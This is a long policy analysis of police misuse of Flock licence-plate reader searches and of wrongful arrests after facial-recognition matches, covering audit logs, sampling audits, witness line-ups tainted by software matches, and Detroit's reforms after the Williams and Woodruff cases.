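According to the ACLU of Oregon, a search on Flock's network leaves an entry in the audit log of every agency whose cameras it covers. Outsiders could therefore find misuse, since a Milwaukee officer's search might appear in a log that another police department, perhaps in another state, releases under a public records law. The website Have I Been Flocked collects those logs and lets people look up their own plates. The Braselton police chief's ex-girlfriend believed he had looked her up only once, but she found more searches when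 she checked the site.

Flock has since made misuse much harder to detect this way. According to a police reply quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, the company removed license plates and officers' names from network logs in December 2025 to protect officers and active investigations. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (2026) points out that this change would have hidden the searches in the Milwaukee case.

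The company's concern is reasonable, because publishing a plate can warn a suspect or reveal that police looked up an innocent driver. But redacting plates also removes a method of detecting misuse that has worked. A state could instead give the full logs to an independent office and let people ask whether anyone had searched for their car without a case to justify it.

### What the stated reason is worth

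An audit log records which account ran a search, but it does not prove who was using the account, as the Indianapolis case suggests, or whether the stated reason was true. It may also omit the search's outcome. *Louisville police share data with national immigration dragnet* (Kentucky Center for Investigative Reporting, 2025) found that logs in Louisville recorded no outcomes and often gave only a one-word reason, so nobody could use them to verify what police had been looking for.

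Such entries are common. According to the Institute for Justice, three reasons ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years in Norfolk, Virginia, and one officer repeatedly wrote "la la la la" without anyone noticing. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, told The Washington Post that 85% of searches in the city's logs had a one-word reason and under 3% had a link to a criminal case. *Only a Third of Flock's Surveillance Cameras Appear in Public Agency Records* (de Boer, 2026) summarises a Pew analysis which found that "investigation" or a similar term is the most common reason nationally, appearing in 19% of searches that give one.

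The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that officers required to give a reason for a search had entered text such as "LMAO", "idk" and strings of random letters. International Business Times' *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'* reports that "TBD" appeared in more than 6,300 searches by over 30 agencies. These entries show that nobody was enforcing the requirement. They are poor evidence of stalking, because an officer chasing a stolen car may well type only "stolen" before searching.

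A dishonest officer can enter a plausible reason for a search, so an auditor who read only the reasons would probably question the officer who wrote "LMAO" first. The officer in Shively gave a drug investigation as the reason for his searches, although the woman was not the subject of one, according to KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*. In Haines City, the stated reasons included road rage, theft and drug possession. An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, labelled searches for his girlfriend as "welfare" checks, and later received six months in jail.

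Late in 2025, Flock replaced the free-text box with a list of offence types. EFF objects that this makes improper searches easier to hide, since every entry now looks legitimate. That seems right where officers lie about why they are searching. Flock is also letting cities use the list to block outside searches for chosen offence types, such as immigration, but this too relies on officers selecting the true offence type.

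A case number is more useful because an auditor can open the case file and check whether the plate is relevant to it. Flock has let agencies require one since July 2025. It will make case codes compulsory by the end of 2026, except in emergencies, when an administrator must review the search afterwards. Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, says officers have easily got round required reasons before. The investigator in Albany County allegedly entered false reasons or case numbers for some searches. But the sheriff's office could show they were false once it checked, and prosecutors added a charge of falsifying business records.

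Police can log a true reason for a search that is still questionable. School police in Buford, Georgia, gave "residency verification" as the reason for more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026, over half of their total. They were checking whether pupils lived in the district. EFF criticises the practice, but school officials defend it. The log entries for such searches are accurate, so an auditor can object only if a law or policy limits what the cameras may be used for.

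Thirteen states require police to audit plate-reader searches, and at least eight have made misuse a crime, the Post reports. Idaho is not among them. A sheriff there looked up his wife's car hundreds of times and argued that he was checking the system's reliability. The attorney general brought no charges and said that misuse of a plate reader was not a crime in itself.

In Missouri, the governor ordered police to delete license plate data after 30 days unless they need it for an investigation, according to KCUR's *Flock data from Kansas City, Kansas, got searched 1 million times* (2026). Flock now recommends seven days, but existing customers keep their current retention periods. Deleting data sooner limits how much of a person's past an officer can reconstruct. It does little against an officer who searches every day and needs only the latest sighting.

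### One search in a hundred

British forces must audit 1% of retrospective face searches. If an auditor reviews the same share of searches at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of n improper searches is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for a single improper search. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the auditor recognises one in ten of the improper searches in the sample.

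| Improper searches | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Chance that the auditor recognises at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 179 (as in Milwaukee) | 83% | 16% |
| 717 (as in Haines City) | 99.9% | 51% |

A 1% audit would almost certainly have selected some of the Haines City searches, probably about seven. But an auditor who saw one entry marked "reckless driving" in March and another marked "theft" in June would have had no reason to question either. The audit would help only if the auditor compared each sampled search with its case file, which would raise the one-in-ten figure considerably.

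The number of searches also makes auditing difficult. Police ran almost 1.1 million searches on data from Kansas City, Kansas, in six months or less. Reviewing one per cent of them, about 11,000 searches, would take more than 900 hours at five minutes each. Many of the searches came from other states, and a Kansas auditor can't open a case file in Houston. It makes more sense for each agency to audit its own officers' searches, including those of other agencies' data.

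Smaller workloads look manageable. Reviewing one per cent of Norfolk's 230,000 searches at five minutes each would take about two hours a week, although a proper review of a case file may well take longer. The Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing the city, says that those responsible for Norfolk's audits have too few staff to review the records effectively. If so, the city could solve much of the problem by giving someone time to do the reviews.

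Reviewing every search isn't necessarily better if the review is shallow. Atlanta's police examined 115,578 searches and found 99.93% of them within policy, leaving 79 for further investigation, according to KISS 104.1's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026). That result is reassuring if reviewers compared the searches with case files, but the Haines City searches might also have passed if reviewers mainly checked that each entry had an acceptable reason.

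### Looking for patterns

The best clue to deliberate misuse is an officer repeatedly looking up the same car, and a random sample of single searches loses that pattern. Suppose an officer in a department that makes 100,000 searches a year has looked up an ex-girlfriend's plate 50 times. A 1% sample has a 39% chance of including any of those searches, and if it does, it will most likely include only one. If the auditor instead counts how often each officer has searched for each plate and starts with the highest counts, all 50 searches appear together, probably near the top of the list.

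Even a simple count of searches per user can be informative. Livingston (2026) reports in *Tracking Flock use in a small county* that one deputy in Macon County, North Carolina, made 28% of the county's searches during its two-year contract. The sheriff's office later fired him for misusing the system. A high share doesn't prove misuse, since one person in a small office may do most of the searching, but it is a good reason to ask why that person searches so often.

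Flock's audit tool, launched in April 2026, automates this kind of monitoring. The company described earlier auditing as "manual, tedious, and reactive" (Augusta CEO, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance*, 2026). The tool alerts administrators to activity that is unusual for their agency, such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. According to Techlicious (2026), it also flags a plate that an officer has looked up under several case numbers, and the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited it with uncovering misuse by three deputies.

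The tool also caught the Shively officer, but apparently months after the last of his 2,048 searches. He made 241 of them while the woman had a protection order against him. A flag in January could have spared her most of the searches. Flock plans to automatically suspend accounts whose activity meets its criteria for abnormal behaviour until an administrator has reviewed the activity. More than a third of its customers had turned on the audit tool by mid-August, and Flock will require the rest to do so by the end of 2026.

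Arrests show that the tool can find misuse, but not how much it misses or how often it flags legitimate searches. Marlow wants an independent evaluator to test it, which seems reasonable for a compulsory safeguard. Because the tool compares searches with an agency's typical use, it will probably miss misuse that is common there, such as officers looking up their relatives.

Automated alerts can also miss serious misuse that involves very few searches. In Stow, Massachusetts, an officer allegedly used Flock and other databases to stalk a former partner who said she had changed her identity to escape him. A single successful search could put someone in that position in danger without creating a pattern to detect. Random checks against case files might catch that search, so a force has reason to keep doing them alongside the alerts.

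Alerts also have to reach someone willing to act. In Braselton, the person making the searches ran the police department. A state could send alerts about chiefs, sheriffs and internal investigators to an outside body.

### Searches made through somebody else

A police force's log normally covers only searches on systems the force runs or pays for. In 2024, New York detectives wanted to identify a pro-Palestinian protester accused of throwing an object at a student at Columbia University. NYPD policy barred them from searching beyond arrest and parole photographs without special approval. Amsterdam News (2025) reports that the detectives relied on a fire marshal's access to Clearview AI, which holds billions of pictures, many from social media.

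In emails quoted by the Legal Aid Society, the marshal wrote that he had run a photo "through our facial" and that it had led to a recent graduate of a local high school. He offered to get the man's driver's licence photo if the detective could find a name. The marshal replied "Bingo" after the detective sent a name, date of birth and licence number.

The emails came out in the criminal case. Judge Valentina Morales found that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not", and that the search "clearly contravene[d] official NYPD policy", as Biometric Update reports. She dismissed the case in June 2025, but on speedy-trial grounds, according to the ruling on FindLaw. internetcases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* explains that prosecutors had not been diligent in obtaining and disclosing records from the two departments. The ruling is therefore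 weak evidence that an unauthorised face search is enough to end a prosecution.

The detective was working on a real case, not misusing the search for private ends. But an auditor who read every entry in the NYPD's face search log would not have found the search. By contrast, the NYPD did log the 98 requests to the border agency. The Legal Aid Society also alleges that in another case the department's central unit found no match, and a second NYPD unit produced one a few hours later.

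The city's watchdog has recommended formal authorisation and auditable records for searches through outside agencies. Officers who want to avoid the rules may not record a search that an outside agency runs as a favour. The department could reduce that risk by requiring detectives to state in the case file where every suspect's name came from. A supervisor or defence lawyer would then notice a name with no source.

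Police can also gain access to plate-reader data without a city council's review. AZCIR's *Arizona police access Flock's national database for free, and with no contract* found more than 110,000 searches by Arizona agencies that had no paid contract with the company. Phoenix police made most of them, under a free agreement that the chief signed in 2021 and the city council never considered. The searches continued for months after the agreement expired, which a city spokesperson blamed on Flock being slow to remove their access. A council can hardly ask for an audit of a system it doesn't know its police are using, though these findings don't show that officers searched for private reasons.

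A setting can also give outsiders access that the owner never approved. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) describes a Californian city where a "statewide lookup" feature was on for 29 of 30 cameras without the city's knowledge. More than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. Their officers presumably had valid logins from their own departments, so a list of the city's authorised users would not have stopped them.

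### Whether logs deter

Langley told the Post that Flock can't change human nature but can make sure officers know they will be held accountable. The prospect of being held accountable did not deter everyone, since most of the accused in the known cases apparently searched hundreds of times under their own names. It is impossible to tell from these cases how many other officers were tempted but decided against it.

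Whether a search log deters misuse probably depends partly on whether officers expect anyone to read it. An officer in Niceville, Florida, who lost his job after 192 improper searches, told a newspaper that his department did too few audits and that nearly everyone in it misused the system. His chief replied that an audit had found only one offender. The officer had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but if he believed that nobody read the log, it could hardly have deterred him.

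Penalties are also unpredictable. A lieutenant in Fort Bend County, Texas, received a two-day suspension for dozens of searches, while other officers have lost their careers or gone to jail. An officer who fears being caught through the log may also use a colleague's account.

Researchers could use Flock's new requirements to measure deterrence. They could count repeated searches for plates that appear in no case file, before and after each agency turns on the audit tool. The early adopters volunteered, so they may already have been more careful. Later adopters will turn it on at about the same time, after months of news about arrests, which may itself have deterred some officers.

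A police force could run a cleaner test by telling a randomly chosen half of its officers that auditors will compare all their searches with case files, then checking both halves in the same way. The number of automated alerts would be a poor measure of the result, because officers can learn to stay below the level that triggers one.

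## Wrongful arrests in which a person had checked the match

Detroit police jailed Robert Williams for a theft he had nothing to do with. Closer auditing would not have helped him, because the search that produced his name was part of a real investigation. In his case and others like it, at least one person looked at the match before police made an arrest. Most of the details come from lawyers for the people arrested, who naturally blame the police. Porcha Woodruff's case is better documented because a judge has reviewed evidence from both sides.

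### A witness who had only seen the video

On 2 October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed for Williams, gives his account of the investigation. A detective chose a still in which a baseball cap hid part of the thief's face. The police chief later conceded that the still was blurry. A check on image quality might have stopped the facial recognition search, but Detroit had no policy on facial recognition when the detective requested the search in March 2019.

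The Michigan State Police ran the search and returned Williams's name with a warning, in capital letters, that it was an investigative lead, not probable cause. The matching picture came from his expired driver's licence. The state also had his current licence photo, which did not come up as a likely match. That should have made a reviewer suspicious, since two pictures of the right man would probably both resemble the thief. Detroit police did not ask for the match's score or the other candidates.

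In April, the department began requiring a second trained examiner to review new leads, but not old ones. The detective who took over the case in May relied on the March result without a review.

The detective then needed a witness. A sales assistant had talked to the thief for about 25 seconds, but no shop employee took part in a line-up. Instead, he turned to a security consultant who had seen the thief only on the shop's video. According to the complaint, police had told her about the match, and she held a still from the video beside the six photographs while she chose. Like the software, she was comparing images, because she had no memory of seeing the thief in person.

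A sergeant who worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience approved the warrant request. The request described the search result as a "hit" and did not mention that the consultant had not witnessed the theft. A prosecutor and a magistrate accepted it. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Officers saw their mistake when he held the picture up next to his own face.

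The police chief called the detective's work "sloppy", and the city later paid Williams $300,000. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* shows that Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in July 2019, sued the same detective. The detective's involvement in both cases gives some support to the view that the fault lay with an individual, but Woodruff's case fits that explanation much less well.

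### A lead that seven people accepted

In January 2023, a man stole a driver's car at gunpoint in Detroit, apparently with the help of a woman who had spent part of the day with the driver. The next day, a camera filmed her leaving the driver's phone at a petrol station. The detective sent stills to the department's intelligence unit, which by then had peer review, a check that Williams's match had not received. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes what happened next.

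| Who checked | What they did |
|---|---|
| Search operator | Reduced 73 candidates to one, Porcha Woodruff |
| Crime analyst | Reviewed the operator's choice and agreed |
| Unit manager | Confirmed it |
| The driver | Picked Woodruff's photograph from a line-up |
| Police captain | Approved the warrant request |
| Prosecutor | Authorised it |
| Magistrate | Signed the warrant |

The court record does not show how the operator chose one face from the 73. An expert witness for the detective said that the operator had completed an FBI-sponsored course in comparing faces, but the judge, Judith Levy, noted that the expert gave no information about the operator's method. The still was also poor, with a hat hiding the woman's forehead and eyebrows.

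The detective read Woodruff's criminal record before requesting the warrant. The record listed a tattoo on her upper right arm, but the detective had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. The detective left this discrepancy out of the request. Levy thought the omission may have been negligent, but pointed out that the tattoo could have been small, faded or out of view.

When officers brought Woodruff in on 16 February, the detective realised at once that Woodruff was the wrong woman, because she was eight months pregnant. The detective said she couldn't disregard a valid warrant. She told the magistrate about the mistake and tried to reach the prosecutor. Police released Woodruff that evening, and she went to hospital, where staff treated her for contractions. The charges against her remained for almost three weeks.

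Levy ruled for the detective in August 2025. To win, Woodruff had to show that the detective had knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate, and Levy found no evidence of that. She did not decide whether a match followed by a line-up is enough for an arrest, because Woodruff's lawyer had chosen not to argue the point. The lawyer said he planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

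### A regular customer from 300 miles away

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Local police asked neighbouring forces for help, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search. The software returned Robert Dillon, who lived 300 miles away in Fort Myers, as a "93% match", according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). That figure did not mean he was 93% likely to be the culprit.

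Police looked for evidence beyond the match. They phoned Dillon, who denied any involvement and told them about a distinctive scar running from his hairline to his nose. They also searched number-plate readers and found no sightings of his car near the restaurant. This evidence gave them reasons to doubt the match, though it was not conclusive, since a guilty man could lie and use another car. ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* alleges that the police warrant application omitted the plate search and Dillon's statement that he had never been to the town. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, police should have tested the match against his alibi instead of treating it as the main evidence that the alibi was false.

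Two news reports describe the witness evidence against Dillon differently. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reports that two witnesses picked him from a group of similar photographs. Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas sheriff among defendants in lawsuit over wrongful AI identification* describes only one witness, a manager who had not seen the man approach the girl but recognised him as a regular customer.

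A manager may be better than a stranger at recognising a customer she often serves. But if the man was a regular, as she said, he was very unlikely to live five hours' drive away, so her description counted against the photograph she picked.

Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charge two months later. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses police of letting software "stand in for an investigation". Sheriff T.K. Waters has said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause. According to the police, officers followed that rule because they also had a witness identification.

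### A match that turned into a recognition

Kimberlee Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland when somebody impersonated bank customers there and withdrew thousands of dollars in December 2019 and January 2020. The bank's investigator sent a picture of the culprit to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU write that somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. It is unclear who ran the search or which software they used.

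The bank's investigator told police in Montgomery County that the name came from facial recognition software. Ten days later, he told police in two other counties, including Anne Arundel, that the culprit "was recognized as" Williams, a suspect in the earlier case, but did not mention a face search. ACLU (2026) quotes both memos in a letter to Anne Arundel County's police chief.

A Montgomery County detective emailed colleagues, including the Anne Arundel detective, that he did not know how the bank had identified Williams and wanted a separate verification. The Anne Arundel detective compared the bank's pictures with Williams's old arrest photographs, noted her arrests for writing bad cheques, and concluded that she was the culprit. A Prince George's County detective also relied on her resemblance to the pictures, according to a similar letter from ACLU (2026).

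Both detectives checked the match, but against the same kind of evidence that the software used. The bad cheques may also have swayed the Anne Arundel detective, as a criminal record swayed Stewart and Kukucka's volunteers.

Neither county's police had a facial recognition policy at the time. Maryland law now requires independently obtained evidence, but a detective who thinks a bank employee recognised the suspect without software won't know the rule applies. Police could find out by asking anyone who supplies a suspect's name how they got it.

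In June 2021, Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base in Oklahoma, where guards checked her identity and found a Maryland warrant. She spent six months in jail before the last of the three counties dropped its charges.

### An arrest on another force's behalf

Thames Valley Police were investigating a burglary in Milton Keynes when a search of the Police National Database matched a CCTV still to Alvi Choudhury, who lived more than 100 miles away in Southampton. His solicitor, Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before.

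Under the British procedure, the operator and the investigator should both have compared the pictures, and under national guidance, police were supposed to treat the result only as a lead. Gould alleges that officers noticed both men looked Asian but missed clear differences between them. The database photograph was more than four years old. Gould also cites government test results in which the software's false match rate was 5.3% for Asian men and zero for white men, so the software was more likely to give reviewers a false match for Choudhury than for a white man.

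Choudhury is suing. His lawyer alleges that Hampshire Police arrested him at Thames Valley's request and held him for almost ten hours, and that the officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he was not the man in the still. As a simple precaution against such delays, a force that asks another to arrest somebody after a face match could send the still with the request, so that the officers can compare it with the person before making the arrest.

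### Why witnesses pick the software's choice

Williams, Woodruff and Dillon all went to jail after someone picked them from a line-up that a face search had tainted. Yu and Wessler count at least seven such wrongful arrests in the United States.

When a face search leads police to an innocent man, it has selected him because he looks like the robber. The other five people in a photo line-up may fit only a general description, which leaves him as the closest likeness. If police had instead suspected him because his car was near the robbery, he would resemble the robber only by chance, and a witness would have little reason to pick his photograph over the others.

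The effect can be large. In this invented example, police put each of 100 suspects in a six-person line-up, and 40 are guilty. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. When the culprit isn't there, half of the witnesses pick somebody anyway. If all six faces are equally similar to the culprit's, one in six of those choices falls on the innocent suspect. For a lookalike found by software, the table uses an assumed figure of four in five.

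| How police found the suspects | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Share of picked suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence unrelated to their faces | 24 of 40 | 5 of 60 | 83% |
| Face search | 24 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 50% |

Before the line-up, 40% of the suspects were guilty. Police therefore learn a great deal from a witness's choice in the first row and very little from one in the second, although the witnesses are equally honest and have equally good memories.

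Argueta and colleagues found that the witness's confidence is a poor guide too. The driver in Woodruff's case had spent hours with the woman and said he was sure.

Police could fill the line-up with known innocent people who, according to the software, look as much like the culprit as the matched person does. Witnesses who guessed would then spread their choices more evenly, but witnesses who remembered the culprit would find the task harder. After Woodruff's arrest, Detroit's police chief accepted that including the person who looks most like the culprit can taint a line-up, and his department has since stopped seeking warrants based only on a match and a line-up.

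The legal position is less clear than the ACLU suggests in its letters about Kimberlee Williams. The ACLU quotes a sentence from Levy's order as a court's explanation that a witness shown a false match in a line-up is likely to select it. In that sentence, Levy was summarising an argument the ACLU had made. Levy treated the argument sympathetically but expressly did not rule on it.

Even someone who knows the suspect can wrongly confirm a match. In 2022, Maryland transit police asked Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer to confirm a face match. The officer did so, contributing to Sawyer's arrest, but later retracted the identification.

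### Evidence that could have come out differently

Corroboration is more useful if it would have looked different had the software picked the wrong person. A detective who compares the two faces again will often see the same resemblance even when the match is wrong. A phone location record is much more informative, because an innocent man's phone will usually have been somewhere else at the time of the crime.

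Detroit police had this better kind of evidence in both cases. They suspected the watch thief of stealing from other shops and had a number plate linked to him but not to Robert Williams. In the carjacking, the driver said the woman called herself Trinidad. The day before the line-up, police caught a man in the stolen car. He recognised the woman's picture, gave the same first name and said they were Facebook friends. His friends list might have led police to her without a face search.

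Evidence that a suspect was elsewhere varies in strength. A suspect who lives far away is less likely to be guilty, but may have travelled. Relatives who provide an alibi may be lying, while employers' records are harder to dismiss. Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* describes how Jalil Richardson from North Carolina spent weeks in a Jacksonville jail over a stolen car after a face match. He got out when his lawyer produced timesheets showing he had been at work.

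Meeting the suspect was also an effective check. Officers recognised the mistake soon after they saw Woodruff, Choudhury and Robert Williams in person, but all three were already in custody. For a theft or a burglary, an officer could often visit the suspect before making an arrest. That is riskier in an armed carjacking, because a guilty suspect might run or destroy evidence. But Woodruff lived fifteen minutes away, and her lawyer argued that police could have watched her house or car and seen that she was heavily pregnant.

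### How common these failures are

The Washington Post had detailed records from 23 police departments and found in January 2025 that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified through facial recognition without other evidence. According to *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025), these departments had ignored local standards. Some officers treated the software's suggestions as facts, calling one result a "100% match".

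The newspaper counted a department if even one of its arrests after a match lacked corroboration, so the finding does not mean that two-thirds of such arrests lacked it. The 23 departments also may not be typical, because few departments keep records of how they use facial recognition, and those that do could be more careful than the rest.

The Post also examined eight wrongful arrests. Police failed to check an alibi in six and to collect important evidence in five. They ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three cases and contradictory evidence in two. In one case, DNA and fingerprints pointed to somebody else. Checking an alibi requires no skill at comparing faces, so better training in face matching would not have corrected the most common failure.

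The number of known cases has grown since then. In April 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 people whom police had arrested between February 2019 and August 2025. Richardson is not on their list, so there are at least 15 known cases. One of the 14 is Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. The reviewers in New York's chain compare faces, and a photograph of a face gives little indication of height.

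These cases can show which safeguard failed and how, but not how often reviewers fail, because people do not sue over wrong matches that an analyst correctly rejected. Fifteen wrongful arrests could be what remains of 1,500 wrong matches if reviewers stop 99% of them, or of 30 if reviewers stop only half.

The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than 15. Prosecutors often don't have to tell defendants about a face search, so some people may never learn why police suspected them. Kimberlee Williams's case became public almost five years after her arrest. Others may have pleaded guilty to crimes they did not commit, or lacked the money to sue.

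### One digit on a number plate

Number-plate readers are a simpler test of whether officers carry out a check, because anyone can compare two plate numbers. San Francisco police knew that their readers made mistakes and required officers to confirm a plate by eye before stopping a car. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a stop in which officers had not confirmed the plate.

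One night in March 2009, a licence plate reader misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's Lexus and matched the car to a wanted truck. The officers in the car with the reader could not make out the plate in the dark, and the sergeant who stopped Green did not read all of it. Officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her before they discovered the error. An appeals court overturned a ruling in favour of the police and held that a jury should decide whether the stop was reasonable.

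This check required no training and would have taken the sergeant seconds. The make of the vehicle was another clue. When two sets of officers can each verify an alert, a rule needs to specify who is responsible for doing so.

### When officers break the rules, and when they follow them

Police defend face searches by saying that matches have helped to solve serious crimes and that wrongful arrests happen when officers break sound rules. Supporters described Robert Williams's arrest as an isolated mistake of this kind.

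The benefits of the searches, which the British inspectorate also considers valuable, are a good reason to continue them but a much weaker reason to arrest people without corroboration. If a match leads police to the right person, they can still look for phone records or stolen goods before making an arrest. Requiring corroboration hinders them only when such evidence doesn't exist, takes too long to find or can't be sought without alerting the suspect.

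The claim about broken rules fits some of the five cases better than others. Choudhury's lawyer alleges a clear breach of national guidance, and the police chief criticised the detective in Robert Williams's case. But the detectives in Kimberlee Williams's case had no facial recognition policy to break. Michigan Public (2023) reported that when Detroit adopted the software, its police department promised never to arrest anyone on a match alone. The department kept that promise in Woodruff's case, since the driver had also identified her. The rule failed because it allowed police to count evidence that the match had influenced.

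A well-written rule protects people only when officers follow it. Suppose investigators receive wrong matches for 100 people, and a proper search for independent evidence would clear 90 of them. If investigators always carry out that search, ten people remain under suspicion. If they do so in only 70% of cases, 37 remain. A force that knows its investigators often skip the search should plan for 37 and not present its safeguard as if only ten would remain.

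Prosecutors and magistrates could raise that 70%, because they see a case before police have arrested anyone, but only if they know what to ask about. The warrant requests for Robert Williams and Woodruff, and allegedly the one for Dillon, left out facts that cast doubt on the match. A standard form could require the officer to state that a face search produced the suspect's name, list the evidence that does not depend on the person's appearance, and disclose anything that points to somebody else. An officer with no evidence beyond the person's appearance would then have to explain why the arrest should go ahead.

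## What happened when rules or settings were tightened

Detroit police must now fill in a form of this kind before they arrest anyone whose name came from a face search. This requirement is one of several reforms that followed the arrests of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, and the department has since almost stopped using facial recognition. British police chiefs raised the face-search threshold on the Police National Database in 2024, then lowered it again when forces objected to the results.

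### Three rounds of rules in Detroit

Detroit police bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet. The Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the department, approved the first policy in 2019. It restricted searches to violent crimes and home invasions, banned searches on live video and mobile devices, and required a supervisor to approve each match. Officers could treat a match only as a lead.

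The limit on which crimes qualify for a search would have prevented the one that led to Williams's arrest, because stealing watches from a shop is not on the list. It could not have protected Woodruff, because carjacking is a form of robbery, which is on the list. In September 2020, a Michigan public radio station reported police assurances that strict policies now prevented such mistakes (WCMU, 2020), but officers arrested Woodruff less than three years later.

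Detroit police tightened their rules a second time in August 2023, after Woodruff sued. Two captains now had to review any warrant request that followed a face search, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. Officers could no longer run line-ups in their own cases, and witnesses would see one photograph at a time, shown by someone who didn't know which person was the suspect. The police chief also demanded other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

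The third round settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The full terms are in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), and several directly address what went wrong in the earlier cases.

| What went wrong | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| A woman who had seen only the video picked Williams | A witness must have seen the culprit in person |
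| Police put the software's candidate straight into a line-up | A supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect |
| Police obtained warrants with a match and a line-up | Police need further independent evidence, and two commanders must approve the request in writing |
| The search missed Williams's current licence photo | The match report must state how many other pictures of the person the database holds, and their dates |
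| The warrant request gave a misleading account of the evidence | Police must attach the match report to the request |

The main change under these rules is that police must now find other evidence before holding a line-up. Few of the rules are meant to make officers better at comparing faces. Two examiners and a supervisor must still approve each match, but three people had already done that in Woodruff's case.

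In the earlier invented example of 100 suspects found by face searches, witnesses picked 24 guilty people and 24 innocent ones. Suppose police first look for independent evidence, and this clears 50 of the 60 innocent suspects but also rules out four of the 40 guilty ones. Witnesses would then pick about 22 guilty people and four innocent ones. The guilty share of those picked would rise from 50% to about 84%, even though the witnesses' memories are no better.

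The rule about photographs gives much less protection. Police cannot put the picture the software returned into a line-up, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024). They can apparently use another picture of the same person, who will still look like the culprit.

The form has weaknesses too. Detectives tick the kinds of evidence they have, including DNA, fingerprints, phone records and witness statements. A careless detective could tick "witness statements" because a witness picked the suspect from a line-up, which the policy says is not enough. The form also has no box for evidence against the match, such as an alibi.

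All sworn officers must receive yearly training on both policies. Detectives in units that use facial recognition take a more detailed course, which covers poor-quality images and the software's lower accuracy on darker skin. The settlement lists the subjects but does not require a test.

The department also had to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a match. It had to tell the prosecutor about any case in which police had no evidence beyond the match, or beyond the match and a line-up. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the department had finished the audit, but could not immediately supply its findings. The department also said it had no data on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest. That is hard to reconcile with a finished audit, because auditors had to identify those arrests before checking the evidence.

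### From 136 searches to nine

The 2021 and 2023 figures below come from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, and the rest come from BridgeDetroit.

| Year | Searches | Events that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | Police arrest Robert Williams |
| 2021 | 136 | Williams sues |
| 2023 | 100 | Police arrest Woodruff; she sues, and the second round of rules follows |
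| 2024 | 28 | Williams settlement |
| 2025 | 9 | First full year under the settlement |

Detroit police attribute the fall in searches to the settlement's rules, but it began before police put those rules into practice in August 2024. They ran only 28 searches in all of 2024. At the 2023 rate, they would have run about 58 by the end of July.

The changes of August 2023 better explain why searches began to fall. A detective who expects two captains to question the evidence may decide that a search isn't worth the trouble. But Woodruff's lawsuit became news in the same month, and Williams's was still in court. Detectives who feared being sued, or criticised on television, would have cut back at the same time. The settlement may well explain much of the later drop from 28 searches to nine.

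Publicity alone may have reduced searches once before. Police told WCMU that they had used facial recognition 106 times by late September 2020, when activists were calling for a ban. If that figure is comparable with the annual total, they ran only nine more searches that year. They ran 136 in 2021. Officers' caution can evidently wear off, which is a reason to want rules that still apply when it does.

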